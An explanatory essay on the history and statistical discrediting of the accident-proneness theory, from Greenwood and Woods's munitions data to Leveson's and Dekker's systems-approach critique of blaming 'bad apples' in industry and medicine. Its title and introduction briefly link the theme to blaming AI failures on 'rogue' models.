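# The discredited theory of accident proneness and the blaming of "rogue" AI models

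## What Greenwood and Woods found, and how it became a theory about people

Accident proneness is the supposed stable personal trait that makes some people have more accidents than others in the same circumstances. The idea goes back to 1919, when two British researchers, Major Greenwood (Major was his first name) and Hilda Woods, showed that accidents in munitions factories were spread among workers more unevenly than chance alone would produce. Over the next twenty years, psychologists, factory inspectors and American officials turned this statistical finding into a theory that accidents concentrate in a small number of defective people. The theory lost its scientific standing in the 1950s. Safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker still warn against it because it leads people to blame individuals for accidents that a system's design makes likely. People who blame an AI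 failure on a "rogue" model may be repeating the error, depending on what exactly the error was.

### A question from the flying service

*The Causes of Industrial Accidents* (The Hospital, 1919) reported that, at the end of the First World War, industrial accidents killed more than a thousand workers a year in England alone and put over 100,000 on the sick list for a week or more. Wartime investigators had already found that one strong cause was a working condition, the length of the day. Accidents were nearly three and a half times as frequent on a twelve-hour day as on a ten-hour one.

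Greenwood came to the subject from aviation, as he recalled in the discussion printed with Newbold's *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents* (1927). In 1918 he sat on a committee that advised the flying service on medical matters, and the committee wondered whether a pilot who had come through a minor crash might be too shaken to fly again. Greenwood thought the pattern of repeated accidents might show whether one accident changes the chance of the next, whether accidents are pure chance, or whether people differ in their risk from the start. He could not use Air Force records because pilots differed too much in their exposure, meaning the amount and kind of danger each met in a given period. He turned instead to trivial injuries in munitions factories, where many women did the same work under similar conditions. This work led to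 Greenwood and Woods's 28-page report, *The incidence of industrial accidents upon individuals* (1919).

### The shell workers

One group was 647 women who made 6-inch shells between 13 February and 20 March 1918. In *Accident Proneness*, a history of the idea, the traffic statistician Haight (2001) compares their accidents with the numbers expected under two statistical distributions.

| Accidents per woman | Women observed | Poisson | Negative binomial |
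|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The Poisson distribution is the spread of counts to expect if everyone runs the same risk and accidents strike independently. Divide the five weeks into a great many tiny intervals, and suppose that in each of them every woman has the same very small chance of an accident. If λ is the average number of accidents per woman, the proportion of women with exactly n accidents is

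P(n) = e^(−λ) · λ^n / n!

The women had about 301 accidents, or 0.47 each (the caption in Haight has a different figure, evidently a misprint), and that average determines every figure in the Poisson column. Statisticians had by then fitted the distribution to deaths by horse-kick in the Prussian army, telephone traffic and gas molecules, so successfully that they treated it almost as the definition of randomness. But it did not fit the shell workers, because too many of them had no accidents and 26 had three or more, compared with eight in the Poisson column.

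Comparing the mean with the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) shows the same misfit. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, but here the mean is 0.47 and the variance 0.69. Each woman's count varies by luck around her own long-run rate, and this contributes, on average, a variance equal to the mean. Any differences between the women's rates add to it. The surplus of about 0.22 is far too large to be a fluke in a group of 647, and it implies that the rates differed a good deal, with a standard deviation about as large as their mean.

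Luck nevertheless accounts for about two thirds of the variance. Haight goes further and considers the wartime tables close enough to a Poisson distribution to suggest random events. That seems too strong for these counts, but it is a fair corrective to the way people retell them. *Measuring Failures Proneness*, a recent psychological article, gives the usual version, that a small percentage of workers were involved in most of the accidents. This is literally true of the shell workers, since the 68 women with two or more accidents, about a tenth of the group, had 56 per cent of the total. But if all the women had run the same risk, about 8 per cent of them would still have had two or more accidents, and those women would have had over a third of the total. Only the concentration beyond that level is evidence that some women ran a higher risk than others.

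### The Greenwood–Yule model

The last column of the table fits much better. The negative binomial distribution is a more uneven spread than the Poisson, and Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, gave a reason why accident counts might follow it. (G. Udny Yule was a leading statistician of the day.) In their model each worker's count is Poisson, but with her own rate λ, which stays constant through the period. Across the workforce the rates follow what is now known as a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with most people at low rates and a long tail of people at higher ones. Two numbers, k and c, describe the curve; its mean is k/c and its variance k/c². Averaging the Poisson formula over all the workers gives

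P(n) = [c/(c+1)]^k · k(k+1)…(k+n−1) / [n! · (c+1)^n]

which is the negative binomial, with mean k/c and variance k/c + k/c². The shell workers' mean and variance give k ≈ 0.96 and c ≈ 2.1.

Under the fitted model, a woman with no accidents in the five weeks should also expect about 0.3 in the next five, and a woman with three should expect about 1.3. Despite this fourfold difference, roughly a third of the women with three accidents would have none in the next five weeks. Even if the model is exactly right, a short record is a poor predictor of how many accidents a particular woman will have.

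The good fit gives the model only limited support, because two parameters will nearly always fit better than one, as Haight points out. Greenwood and Yule had no theory of human beings behind the gamma curve and, according to Newbold, picked it because it had the right lopsided shape and made the equations easy. They also tried the pilot's case, in which an accident alters the chance of another, but the general solution was too cumbersome to compute with. A simplified version fitted some of the groups fairly well, but they set it aside because it had no theoretical justification. The model with differing accident rates gave reasonable fits to fourteen groups of women. Later mathematicians found that this did not show which explanation was right. Simon (1962), in *An Introduction to the Negative Binomial Distribution and Its Applications*, describes how the same curve can be derived from people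 who differ or from identical people whose risk changes once they have had an accident.

Greenwood and Woods also had evidence that did not depend on the shape of a curve. They compared the same women's accidents in two successive three-month periods and found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7. Some lasting difference between the women, or between their places in the factory, affected how many accidents they had.

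### Liability and proneness

The figures could not show which of the two it was. The λ in the model is a worker's accident liability, meaning her expected number of accidents in a period from all causes, including her job, age and experience as well as any personal trait. Accident proneness would be only the stable personal part of that liability. Webb (1955), in *The Illusive Phenomena in Accident Proneness*, listed other contributors to liability. Fatigue, illness and hangovers are personal but temporary, and poor training can be corrected. Others lie outside the person, such as unclear signals, equipment that fails or responds late, and bad maintenance by somebody else. Webb, who studied accidents among military pilots, noted that the better men often get the harder assignments. They may then have more accidents than their colleagues despite being, if anything, less prone to them.

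"Prone" is a stronger word than "liable". Cresswell and Froggatt observed in *Accident proneness, or variable accident tendency?* (1962) that many who use it mean an "immutable load" that the person bears at all times and in every environment.

Greenwood and Woods described their finding as "unequal initial liability", but they themselves went further in their 1919 report. They wrote that, so far as present knowledge went, repeated accidents under uniform external conditions seemed to be "an affair of personality". Rodgers and Blanchard (1993), who quote this conclusion in *Accident Proneness*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, object that Greenwood and Woods had not studied the personality of a single worker. The conclusion depends entirely on the conditions being the same for everyone, in which case whatever differed must have been in the women. Greenwood had chosen the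 factories with this uniformity in mind. But Haight notes that the periods in the shell workers' table were a composite of times, factories and perhaps shifts, and such a mixture can by itself spread out the accident counts.

### The search for the prone worker

Ethel Newbold, a statistician who worked with Greenwood and Yule, repeated the inquiry on a much larger scale for the Industrial Fatigue Research Board, the government body that had issued the 1919 report. Her 1926 report covered 8,962 workers in a range of industries and 16,188 accidents, nearly all of them small cuts, bruises and burns. In almost every group, the counts were again more uneven than chance would produce. Younger workers had more accidents, even after she allowed for inexperience, and so did workers who often came to the ambulance room with minor ailments.

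The best evidence for a personal factor came from four groups of workers in one factory, where the ambulance room also treated injuries suffered at home. Home and factory accidents correlated at about 0.2 to 0.3. Dangerous factory machines cannot explain this correlation, but differences in workers' readiness to have small injuries treated might, since a worker who goes to the ambulance room for every scratch will have more recorded accidents of both kinds.

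Newbold warned that λ was only an average number of accidents under given conditions, not "any mysteriously vague quality called accident or sickness tendency". She added that no statistical method could separate the personal part of λ from a constant difference in outside risk. She thought some personal tendency was at work, but that the results were still too indefinite for "administrative proposals".

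Others at the April 1927 meeting where she presented this work were less patient. D. R. Wilson, a former factory inspector, said that inspectors had once waited for a machine to hurt people before they guarded it, but could now recognise a dangerous one in advance. He wanted to identify workers likely to have accidents in the same way and keep them out of dangerous jobs. He argued that if a hundred accidents a year fell on 20 workers out of a thousand, rather than on 500, excluding those 20 would disturb the factory very little. Millais Culpin, a doctor who had treated shell-shock, suspected that people with nervous symptoms supplied most of the accidents. A Dr Isserlis pointed out that on the docks, a slip by the man at the derrick kills the man in the hold. A test for proneness would have to identify someone whose name never appears in the accident returns.

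Wilson's plan needed a test, and two psychologists at the Board, Eric Farmer and E. G. Chambers, were trying to build one. In 1926 they reported on some 650 people, including sweet packers and apprentices in the dockyards and the Royal Air Force, who had taken tests of reaction, coordination and similar abilities. They concluded that there was "something called accident proneness" and linked it to poor coordination of senses and movement and to nervous instability. But the combined tests correlated with accidents at only 0.11 on average. Newbold's correction for the luck in short accident records raised this to 0.16, which meant the tests accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in liability. A more impressive figure came from the four male groups, where those who scored below average had 48 per cent more accidents than those above. However, Farmer and Chambers had weighted the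 tests by how well each one matched the accident records, and they called the result tentative. Their second report, in 1929, used thirteen tests and admitted that even with weighting these measured no more than "a portion of the factors" involved. They wrote that an accident rate comes close to a true measure of proneness only over very long exposure, and that anything short of a whole working life gives an imperfect one.

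By then the name was established, though nobody is sure who coined it. Haight guesses that it was Newbold or perhaps Yule, while Rodgers and Blanchard credit Farmer and Chambers with the psychological concept, if not the word. In Rorotoko's *Accident Prone* (2009), the historian John Burnham finds that the idea arose independently in Britain and Germany, and that its developers in the two countries learned of each other only in 1926. Karl Marbe, a psychologist at Würzburg, had compared the accident insurance records of 3,000 German officers and non-commissioned officers over ten years, and found that those with the most accidents in the early years also had more in the later ones. Newbold doubted that Marbe had ruled out lasting differences in how dangerous the men's duties were.

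In the United States, the idea spread from factory workers to drivers. A 1938 report to Congress, *Motor Vehicle Conditions in the United States*, has a section on "The Accident-Prone Driver". According to the passages Haight quotes, a small group of drivers were "definitely accident prone", a much larger group were just as definitely accident free, and one half of a driver's history could be used to predict the other half. Haight judges that almost no research of the time supported this. The idea still appealed to public agencies because, if a few bad drivers caused the accidents, an agency needed only to find them and cancel their licences, which is cheaper than rebuilding roads.

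Part of the report's argument was plainly wrong. The intervals between a driver's accidents did not follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, and the report took this as a sign that a first accident made a second more likely. But the intervals between purely random events follow an exponential curve, with many short gaps and a few long ones, so chance alone produces accidents that look bunched together.

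Farmer and Chambers had meanwhile tested 128 bus drivers and followed their accidents for five years. The correlations between tests and accidents were low, and none was statistically significant. When they compared the best and worst quarters of the drivers on the coordination test alone, they found significant differences in accidents in three of the five years. On this basis they announced in 1939 that accident proneness was "no longer a theory but an established fact", and that screening applicants with the test would reduce accident rates, though they did not try it. Chambers seems to have had second thoughts within two years, in a paper with Yule, but Rodgers and Blanchard remark that later writers kept quoting the 1939 conclusions.

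## Why the theory was discredited, and what survives of it

The theory of accident proneness started from the observation that some people have more accidents than others. Its supporters inferred that people differ in how likely they are to have an accident, and that this difference is a lasting trait. They believed that examiners could detect the trait, with a test or from past accidents, and that employers and licensing authorities could then prevent most accidents by removing the people who had it. The observation was correct, but from the 1940s onwards statisticians and psychologists found that the other claims were either unproven or much weaker than supporters had supposed.

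### What uneven accidents prove

Chance alone concentrates accidents on a few people, just as it concentrates losses on some of the gamblers at Monte Carlo. Haight remarks that one might as well call those gamblers "poverty prone". In 1956 R. L. Moore used British figures, which Haight quotes, to answer the popular argument for accident proneness that a third of drivers had two thirds of the accidents. Britain had about 6 million licensed drivers in 1952, and about 200,000 vehicles were in accidents that injured someone, so at most one driver in thirty had all of that year's injury accidents. In an average hour about 25 drivers had one, so one driver in 240,000 had all of that hour's injury accidents. The group that seems to be at fault shrinks as the period gets shorter, because fewer people have had time to have an accident.

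As with the shell workers, the fair comparison is with the concentration of accidents that chance would produce over the same period. On this measure, drivers look much like the shell workers. *The Effect of Removing Accident Repeaters From the Road* (Ferreira, 1971) used the six-year records of 7,842 California drivers. About 11 per cent of them had 52 per cent of the accidents. If all had been at equal risk, 9 per cent would have had 39 per cent. The drivers therefore also differed in their liability to accidents, though by less than the raw percentages suggest.

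The opposite mistake is to conclude from a good Poisson fit that everyone is alike. Newbold gave the example of 134 miners aged 35 to 44 from one pit. In 1922, 103 made no sickness claim, 27 made one and 4 made two, exactly the numbers a Poisson distribution predicts. She was still confident that a longer record would show differences between the men. The variance due to luck grows in proportion to the length of the record, while the variance due to lasting differences grows with the square of the length. Luck accounts for two thirds of the variance in the shell workers' five-week record. If their rates had stayed constant, it would have accounted for half over ten weeks and about a sixth over a year.

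### Other explanations for the same counts

Workers may differ in their liability to accidents only because their jobs differ. Suppose that the 647 shell workers were identical, but that a quarter of them worked at dangerous benches, where anyone would average 1.29 accidents in five weeks, and the rest at safer ones, where the average was 0.19. The expected numbers of women with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 or more accidents would then be 446, 134, 44, 16, 5 and 2, which are even closer to the actual counts than those from the negative binomial. The counts are therefore compatible with a factory in which no worker is more prone to accidents than any other. The close fit is not evidence that such benches existed, however, because a model with three adjustable numbers will usually fit six counts well.

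Lasting differences between workers are also weak evidence of accident proneness. Newbold calculated how strongly workers' accidents in two periods should correlate if each worker's rate stayed constant, and the actual correlations were reasonably close in 9 of 12 cases. But a worker's rate could also stay constant because she stayed at a dangerous bench.

As J. O. Irwin proved in 1941, the same curve also arises from contagion, the statisticians' name for the pilot's case, in which one accident makes another more likely. In one version, named after the mathematician George Pólya, everyone starts with the same risk, which rises with each accident and falls with time, as it might when workers gain experience. After x accidents in t periods, a worker's accident rate is

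(k + x) / (c + t)

where k and c are the two numbers that describe the Greenwood–Yule curve. But this is also the rate that the Greenwood–Yule model predicts for a worker with x accidents in t periods. In Pólya's model the accidents have changed her, while in Greenwood and Yule's they are evidence of what she was like all along. Accident records alone, however long, cannot separate the two.

Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, addressed the problem of distinguishing proneness from a slightly more general form of Pólya's model. MacKenzie (1985), in *Covariate models for accident data*, still saw "formidable problems of interpretation". The distinction matters in practice because, if accidents change people, testing workers before hiring them will not identify who will have accidents, and an employer would do better to look after workers who have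 just been hurt.

### The railway shunters

One way around this difficulty is to study people who do the same job and check whether those who have more accidents of one kind also have more of another. A. M. Adelstein did this with shunters on the South African railways, the men who move and couple wagons in the yards. According to Haight, he chose them because theirs was the most hazardous occupation with enough accidents to analyse. The shunters had 1,452 accidents over eleven years, in fairly uniform conditions.

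Adelstein reported in 1952 that chance alone could explain how injuries were distributed among the men in their first five years. The men who had the most accidents in their first year did not have a significantly different average rate from the others over the next three years. Injuries at work did not correlate with injuries at home, and minor injuries did not correlate with major ones. He found no good evidence that the same men kept having the same kind of accident. Age and inexperience did matter among new men, but their effect soon faded.

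Adelstein found more sign of proneness in the shunters he could follow for five years than in the shorter records, and still more in the 122 he could follow for eleven. This is what one would expect if the men differed modestly and short records hid the difference, so his data are not evidence that everyone is equally prone. Adelstein himself concluded that proneness probably had little practical importance compared with chance.

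His results count most heavily against a general trait, which should raise a man's accident rate at home as well as in the yard. Newbold had found a correlation between home and factory accidents, but differences in reporting could explain it.

### Detecting the trait

Cresswell and Froggatt pointed out that if a person's proneness never changes, one can divide the population into those who have it and those who do not, or at least rank everyone by how much they have. Psychologists tried to do so for about thirty years. Haight counts hundreds of papers, none of which produced a test that correlated strongly with individuals' accidents. By 1949 the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander had decided that all accidents were deliberate, which would make a person's accident rate a measure of their death wish.

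A low correlation does not prove that a test is useless. Even a test that measured each shell worker's true accident rate perfectly would have correlated with her accidents in those five weeks at only about 0.57, because the rest of the variation was luck. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) uses a computer simulation to make the same point about drivers, whose accidents are so rare that nothing can correlate with them strongly. The DBQ, or Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, asks people about their errors and violations at the wheel. Among 975 drivers who answered it four times, de Winter and colleagues found that pooling the answers raised the correlation between violations and accidents from 0.14 to 0.24.

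The correlation of 0.24 is higher than the 0.11 for Farmer and Chambers's tests, and it suggests that the questionnaire picks up something lasting about drivers or their driving. But it leaves 94 per cent of the variance unexplained. The drivers also reported their own accidents, so candid people would report more violations and more accidents, and people who drive a lot have more opportunity for both.

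### Removing the repeaters

The simplest detector is the accident record itself. Suppose that the shell factories had dismissed every woman with two or more accidents. The calculation can be as generous to the theory as possible. Assume that the Greenwood–Yule model is right, that every difference between the women is a stable personal trait, that working conditions stay the same and that nobody takes over the dismissed women's work. If m is the average number of accidents, a woman with x accidents in one period should expect

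(k + x) / (k/m + 1)

in the next, with m about 0.465 and k about 0.96. This amounts to a weighted average of her own record, which gets a weight of about one third, and the average for the whole group, which gets two thirds.

| Accidents in the five weeks | Women | Accidents they had | Accidents expected in the next five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 0 | 140 |
| 1 | 132 | 132 | 84 |
| 2 or more | 68 | 169 | 76 |

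The 68 women had 56 per cent of the accidents in the first period, but would have only 25 per cent in the second. The women with clean records in the first period would have nearly half, because there are so many of them. If the factories replaced the 68 with average workers, the saving would drop from 25 to about 15 per cent. Even that is optimistic, since Newbold noted that an influx of new workers commonly raises a factory's accident rate. A perfect test would do only somewhat better than the accident record. Under the same model, the tenth of the women with the highest true rates would have about a third of the accidents.

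If the differences came from the benches instead, dismissing the women and hiring others in their place would prevent nothing.

Ferreira tested the policy on the records of his California drivers. He imagined a programme that, at the end of each year, banned every driver who had had two or more accidents since the programme began. After three years it would have removed 306 people, or 4 per cent of the drivers. They had 56 of the 679 accidents in the fourth year (8 per cent). After five years it would have removed 8 per cent of the drivers, who had 17 per cent of the sixth year's accidents.

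Many accidents involve two cars, and removing one of the drivers might not prevent them. Ferreira therefore also worked out the most favourable case, in which repeaters are to blame for all their accidents. Even then, at least four people would have to give up driving to prevent one accident in the fifth year. To prevent half of all accidents, the state would have to ban at least a third of its drivers. The California authorities had also found that as many as 68 per cent of people who lost their licences went on driving.

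The repeaters did have about twice their share of later accidents, and an insurer could reasonably charge them more. But Ferreira's calculation does not separate bad drivers from people who drive long distances or in heavy traffic, so at most part of the excess is evidence of a personal trait.

Bates and Neyman made the most serious case for selection. They worked partly under contract to the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, and had in mind jobs such as flying, where a person's first severe accident is often the last. An employer cannot wait for that accident before judging someone's risk, but might be able to use minor accidents instead. Bates and Neyman assumed that each person's expected number of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of the expected number of severe ones, and showed that selection must then have a substantial effect in some cases. They called this assumption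 "very strong" and had no data to test it directly, although the resulting distribution fitted several similar sets of records well.

The limited evidence on whether workers who had more minor accidents also had more major ones was mixed. In Newbold's figures for 14,524 dockyard workers, major and minor accidents correlated at about 0.25 in six trades and negligibly in the other four. Adelstein found no correlation.

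### What "discredited" means

The theory's scientific reputation fell quickly after the Second World War. In 1946 the psychologist H. M. Johnson reviewed more than two hundred studies of accident-prone drivers. According to Haight, Johnson showed that nearly all their statistical analyses were invalid, inadequate or irrelevant, and that their conclusions did not follow. Arbous and Kerrich were almost as severe in *Accident statistics and the concept of accident-proneness* (1951). Haight quotes their view that "accident-prone Percy" is a figment of the imagination. They praised Greenwood, Yule and Newbold, but blamed Farmer and Chambers for presenting an open question as a proven fact.

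By the late 1950s, Haight writes, serious researchers had stopped using the term "accident proneness". Froggatt, returning to the subject with Smiley in 1964, preferred to speak of a liability that varies over time. Cameron (1975), in *Accident Proneness*, reported that every reviewer of the previous twenty years or so had concluded that accident-prone people contribute little to the total number of accidents, and that better design of machines and safety equipment prevents more accidents than trying to identify such people. Cameron was unconvinced by a then-recent book that argued for identifying them.

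These critics discredited the claims that a small group of people with a fixed trait causes most accidents, that examiners can pick them out in advance, and that removing them would largely solve the problem. They did not show that everyone is equally liable to accidents or that personal differences have no effect on liability, and the evidence is against both ideas.

Haight himself guesses that accident proneness exists. He reasons that some people have clumsier fingers than others but may compensate in ways that make the trait impossible to measure. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because a clumsy person who compensates completely has no more accidents than anyone else, and so is not accident prone in the sense that mattered to Farmer and Chambers.

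### What survives

Some recent researchers defend the old term. Visser, Pijl and colleagues (2007), in *Accident proneness, does it exist?*, collected 79 articles with data on accident rates. Definitions of accident proneness varied too much for them to say how common it is. But when they pooled figures for the general population, they found more people with repeated accidents than chance would produce, and concluded that accident proneness exists. This comparison shows only that liability varies, which Greenwood and Woods had already shown in 1919. It does not control for exposure to risk, which differs between people in the general population, such as roofers and librarians.

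*Accident proneness of bus drivers; controlling for exposure* (2021) addresses that objection more directly. It attributes the earlier negative verdict to faulty methods, and argues that drivers' accident records are impressively stable over time after correcting for the narrow range of the counts. It accepts that stable differences in exposure could be the cause, so it compares part-time drivers with full-time drivers, whose amount of driving varies less. This is a better test than a comparison with chance, but hours are only one part of exposure. A driver may also keep the same difficult route for years.

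The firmest evidence concerns conditions that doctors can diagnose without accident records. *Early life injuries and the development of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, a study of almost 800,000 children, cites decades of research linking the disorder (ADHD) to a 39 to 53 per cent higher risk of injury. In its own data, children with three or more injuries before the age of five were 2.5 times as likely to be diagnosed with ADHD later. Part of the extra risk may come from hazards that the children choose, since ADHD is associated with risk-taking. Unlike the fixed proneness of the old theory, the increase in risk is moderate and medication reduces it.

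McKenna (1983), in *Accident Proneness: A Conceptual Analysis*, proposed that psychologists drop the confused older concept and study individual differences in accident involvement instead. The policy of removing people also outlived the theory in a few places, under other names. Burnham's example, on Rorotoko, is the driver point system, introduced in Connecticut in the 1930s, which takes drivers off the road after repeated traffic offences. Such a system does not depend on a theory of personality, because it penalises drivers for what they have done.

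Even a stable trait may be dangerous only in certain surroundings. Wright (1997), in *Is saying NO to 'accident proneness' throwing the baby out with the bathwater?*, defended the idea that some children are injury-prone, using left-handedness as an example. In one hospital study, 18 per cent of injured children were left-handed, compared with 10.5 per cent of a control group. But left-handed children were no more likely than others to be injured in their own homes. They were about 1.4 times as likely to be injured on the road and 2.6 times as likely on farms, though the farm figure is very uncertain. One explanation is that most tools, equipment and buildings suit right-handed people. Wright wanted schools to give left-handed children tools and protective equipment that they could use safely, and did not suggest keeping them away from danger.

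## How Leveson and Dekker use the theory against blaming individuals

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Australia, use the history of accident proneness to argue that blaming accidents on unreliable people suits the organisations involved but does not remove the danger.

### Leveson's history of blaming workers

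In nineteenth-century America, injured workers had to sue for compensation, and employers almost always won. Leveson (2020) explains in *Safety III* that they won because an employer owed nothing if the worker had contributed to the accident at all, if a fellow worker's negligence had played a part, or if the worker had known of the danger and taken the job anyway. Managers investigated the accidents themselves and usually found workers responsible.

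In 1911, Wisconsin passed a law that made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. It survived in court, other states passed similar laws, and companies put more effort into preventing injuries. By that time, engineers were calling for designers to remove hazards before anything was built. Carl Hansen, who compiled the first published American safety standards in 1914, called forgetfulness "one of the universal frailties of humanity". He wanted machines that would not let workers proceed until they had taken the necessary safety steps. A press that starts only when the operator pushes two buttons, one with each hand, works on a similar principle. It protects careful and careless operators alike, so nobody needs to identify the careless ones.

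In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* that people cause far more accidents than unsafe conditions do. According to Leveson, opponents of safer machinery used this claim to argue that "accident-prone" workers and carelessness were responsible for 85 to 90 per cent of industrial accidents. As evidence, they pointed out that investigators usually blamed the worker, and that accidents continued after factories fitted guards to their machines. Leveson replies that the companies investigating the accidents benefited from blaming workers. She adds that many accidents, such as falls and lifting injuries, did not involve machines, so guards could not have prevented them.

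A motive for blaming workers does not prove that the verdicts were wrong. The motive was also weaker by 1931, because most states had compensation laws and companies had to pay for injuries no matter who was at fault. But blaming a worker's carelessness could still save a company the expense of redesigning its machines.

Leveson's better argument is that preventing the next accident may matter more than establishing who caused the last one. Elsewhere she uses the example of railway coupling, which was part of the work of the South African shunters Adelstein studied. American railwaymen used to step between wagons to join them by hand, and many died. Their employers blamed the deaths on carelessness. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and so in effect banned coupling by hand, and deaths fell. Some of the dead men may well have been careless,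 but automatic couplers protected careless men too, because they no longer had to stand between the wagons.

Leveson's account of the "accident-prone" worker starts from Heinrich, who compared workers with their surroundings as causes of accidents, whereas Greenwood and Woods had compared workers with one another. Workers' mistakes could cause 90 per cent of the accidents in a factory where everyone is equally likely to make one, and dismissing the people who had made them would then achieve nothing. Leveson therefore says little about whether some workers have more accidents than others in the same conditions, but she does show that even a correct finding of "human error" is no reason to leave the machine as it is.

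### Dekker's bad apple theory

In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, Dekker argues against what he calls the bad apple theory, the view in present-day organisations that a system is safe apart from a few unreliable people in it. Managers who hold this view react to an accident by trying to "get rid of them, retrain them, or discipline them", in the words of NWCG's *Punishment Versus Learning*, a training page for American wildland firefighters. Ted Neward writes in his notes on the book that people who hold this view believe clever managers have written rules that would keep everyone safe, and that accidents happen because people with bad attitudes do not follow them.

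The phrase is older than Dekker's book. *A case for revisiting peer review* reports that in 1989 Donald Berwick, a leading figure in American healthcare, attacked a "Theory of Bad Apples" whose followers measured success "by counting heads on platters". The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, replied that 5 to 10 per cent of physicians were incompetent or otherwise problematic, and that removing extreme cases could raise the standard of the whole profession. The leaders of the movement to improve healthcare sided with Berwick.

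Dekker also gives accident proneness a chapter in *Foundations of Safety Science*. His main objection, which Webb had raised about military pilots, is that one cannot compare people's accident rates when their exposure differs. This is a good reason to distrust league tables of accidents, but researchers can at least partly correct for exposure, as the study of bus drivers did.

Dekker's position allows for real differences between people. According to Neward's notes, he treats these differences as the system's responsibility. The organisation chose whom to hire and what work to give them, so it should match the person to the task. Wright's proposal to give left-handed children tools they could use safely follows the same logic.

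### Levitt's complaint

In 2014 the argument over bad apples resumed in medicine. Philip Levitt, a retired neurosurgeon and former chief of staff at two Florida hospitals, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that hospitals had spent more than a decade on a solution "that doesn't address the problem" (the law firm Patrick Malone & Associates quotes the article at length). He meant the systems approach, which hospitals had adopted after *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine. The report estimated that medical errors killed about 98,000 American hospital patients a year and argued that better systems could halve the number within five years. Levitt took the systems approach to mean standard routines such as surgical checklists, and he thought it spared the real culprits, incompetent doctors.

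*Still Unsafe* (Levitt, 2014) makes the case in more detail. Nearly all hospitals in North Carolina had joined a national campaign to introduce such routines, yet researchers found as many serious harms per hundred admissions in 2007 as in 2002. An older Harvard study of 30,000 hospital records in New York attributed 61 per cent of patient harm to mistakes by individual doctors, such as slips in surgery and failures to order the right test, and only 6 per cent to faulty systems. About 2 per cent of American doctors accounted for half the money paid out in malpractice cases over twenty years.

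Levitt concludes from these figures that incompetent doctors cause at least 30 per cent of preventable hospital deaths, or some 42,000 a year. He multiplies 138,000 preventable deaths by 61 per cent and halves the result. Neither the multiplication nor the halving is sound. Competent surgeons also make slips, especially when they are tired or short of help, so the 61 per cent does not measure incompetence. Levitt makes the same leap as the people who quoted Heinrich, from "a person made the mistake" to "a few bad people are the problem". The halving treats a share of malpractice money as if it were a share of deaths. Payouts depend on a doctor's specialty and on the size of a few large awards. They are also rare, so chance alone would concentrate them on a minority of doctors.

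His evidence on discipline is harder to dismiss. The average American hospital drops one doctor from its staff every twenty years, and 47 per cent of hospitals had never reported a doctor to the national database of disciplinary actions, though they had probably employed dangerous ones.

### Dekker and Leveson's answer

Dekker and Leveson responded to Levitt in *The systems approach to medicine*, published in the medical journal *BMJ Quality and Safety*. They argued that Levitt had mistaken checklists for the systems approach, which explains and prevents accidents through the design of the whole system, including its people and their incentives. A doctor's behavior depends partly on pay, time pressure and the quality of the information available, all of which a hospital can change. They wrote that rejecting the approach because checklists have disappointed is like trying a weak treatment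 and concluding that the disease is untreatable.

They also denied that the approach excuses individuals. Surgeons are responsible for operating safely, and others for giving them what they need to do so. In their example, the authorities in New Zealand prosecuted a surgeon over the deaths of several patients. He had been operating with medical students as assistants because the hospital had nobody better. Dekker and Leveson said the prosecution solved nothing, since most surgeons would have run into similar trouble there. This is plausible, but they gave no figures for other surgeons in the same position.

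They add that punishment leads people to hide their errors, so nobody learns from them. They prefer the "just culture" programmes used in aviation, which encourage people to report errors and set out in advance how the organisation will judge unacceptable conduct. But these programmes still depend on the judgment of whoever applies them. An interview on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, where doctors typically found the programmes' outcomes just and nurses typically found them unjust.

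Dekker and Leveson want medicine to get better at checking doctors' competence and stopping incompetent practice. They point out that aviation treats a pilot's competence as too important to leave to the pilot, and has procedures to check it throughout a career and to stop pilots who fall short. Levitt blames institutions as well as doctors. He says that hospitals know who their bad doctors are but keep quiet for fear of fines and bad publicity. Among other remedies, he proposes fining hospitals at least $250,000 if they fail to report a doctor who makes a disabling or fatal error. This would change the hospital's incentives, as a systems approach recommends. The two sides disagree more about how much harm removing dangerous doctors would prevent than about whether to remove them.

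Levitt replied in *Challenging the systems approach* that in practice the approach is inseparable from checklists, protocols and rules, and that it alone had guided medicine's efforts to reduce deaths and injuries since 1999. Dekker and Leveson ended the exchange in October 2014 with a letter titled *The bad apple theory won't work*.

### The complaints against Australian doctors

The best evidence on Levitt's side comes from Australia. In *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, Bismark, Spittal and colleagues (2013) collected 18,907 formal complaints that patients made to health ombudsmen about 11,148 doctors between 2000 and 2011. Three per cent of all practising doctors drew 49 per cent of the complaints, and 1 per cent drew a quarter of them.

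Chance would again produce some of this concentration, but much less of it than among the shell workers. Judging from the figures, about a fifth of doctors had any complaints over a decade, and those who did averaged two each, which comes to roughly 0.4 per doctor across the profession. If all doctors had faced the same risk, the 3 per cent with the most complaints would have had about 17 per cent of the total.

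Past complaints also predicted future ones. After a third complaint, a doctor had a 38 per cent chance of another within a year. The chance was 59 per cent after a fifth and 97 per cent after ten or more. No test or accident record in the history of accident proneness had predicted nearly as well, although the length of the complaint records helps.

Differences in exposure explain part of the pattern. Bismark and colleagues counted doctors, not patients, so a part-time doctor counts as much as one who sees fifty people a day. Compared with general practitioners, plastic surgeons had twice the risk of a repeat complaint, while anaesthetists, who mostly treat unconscious patients, had a risk about a third lower. The predictions take specialty, age, sex and location into account, but the headline figure of 3 per cent does not.

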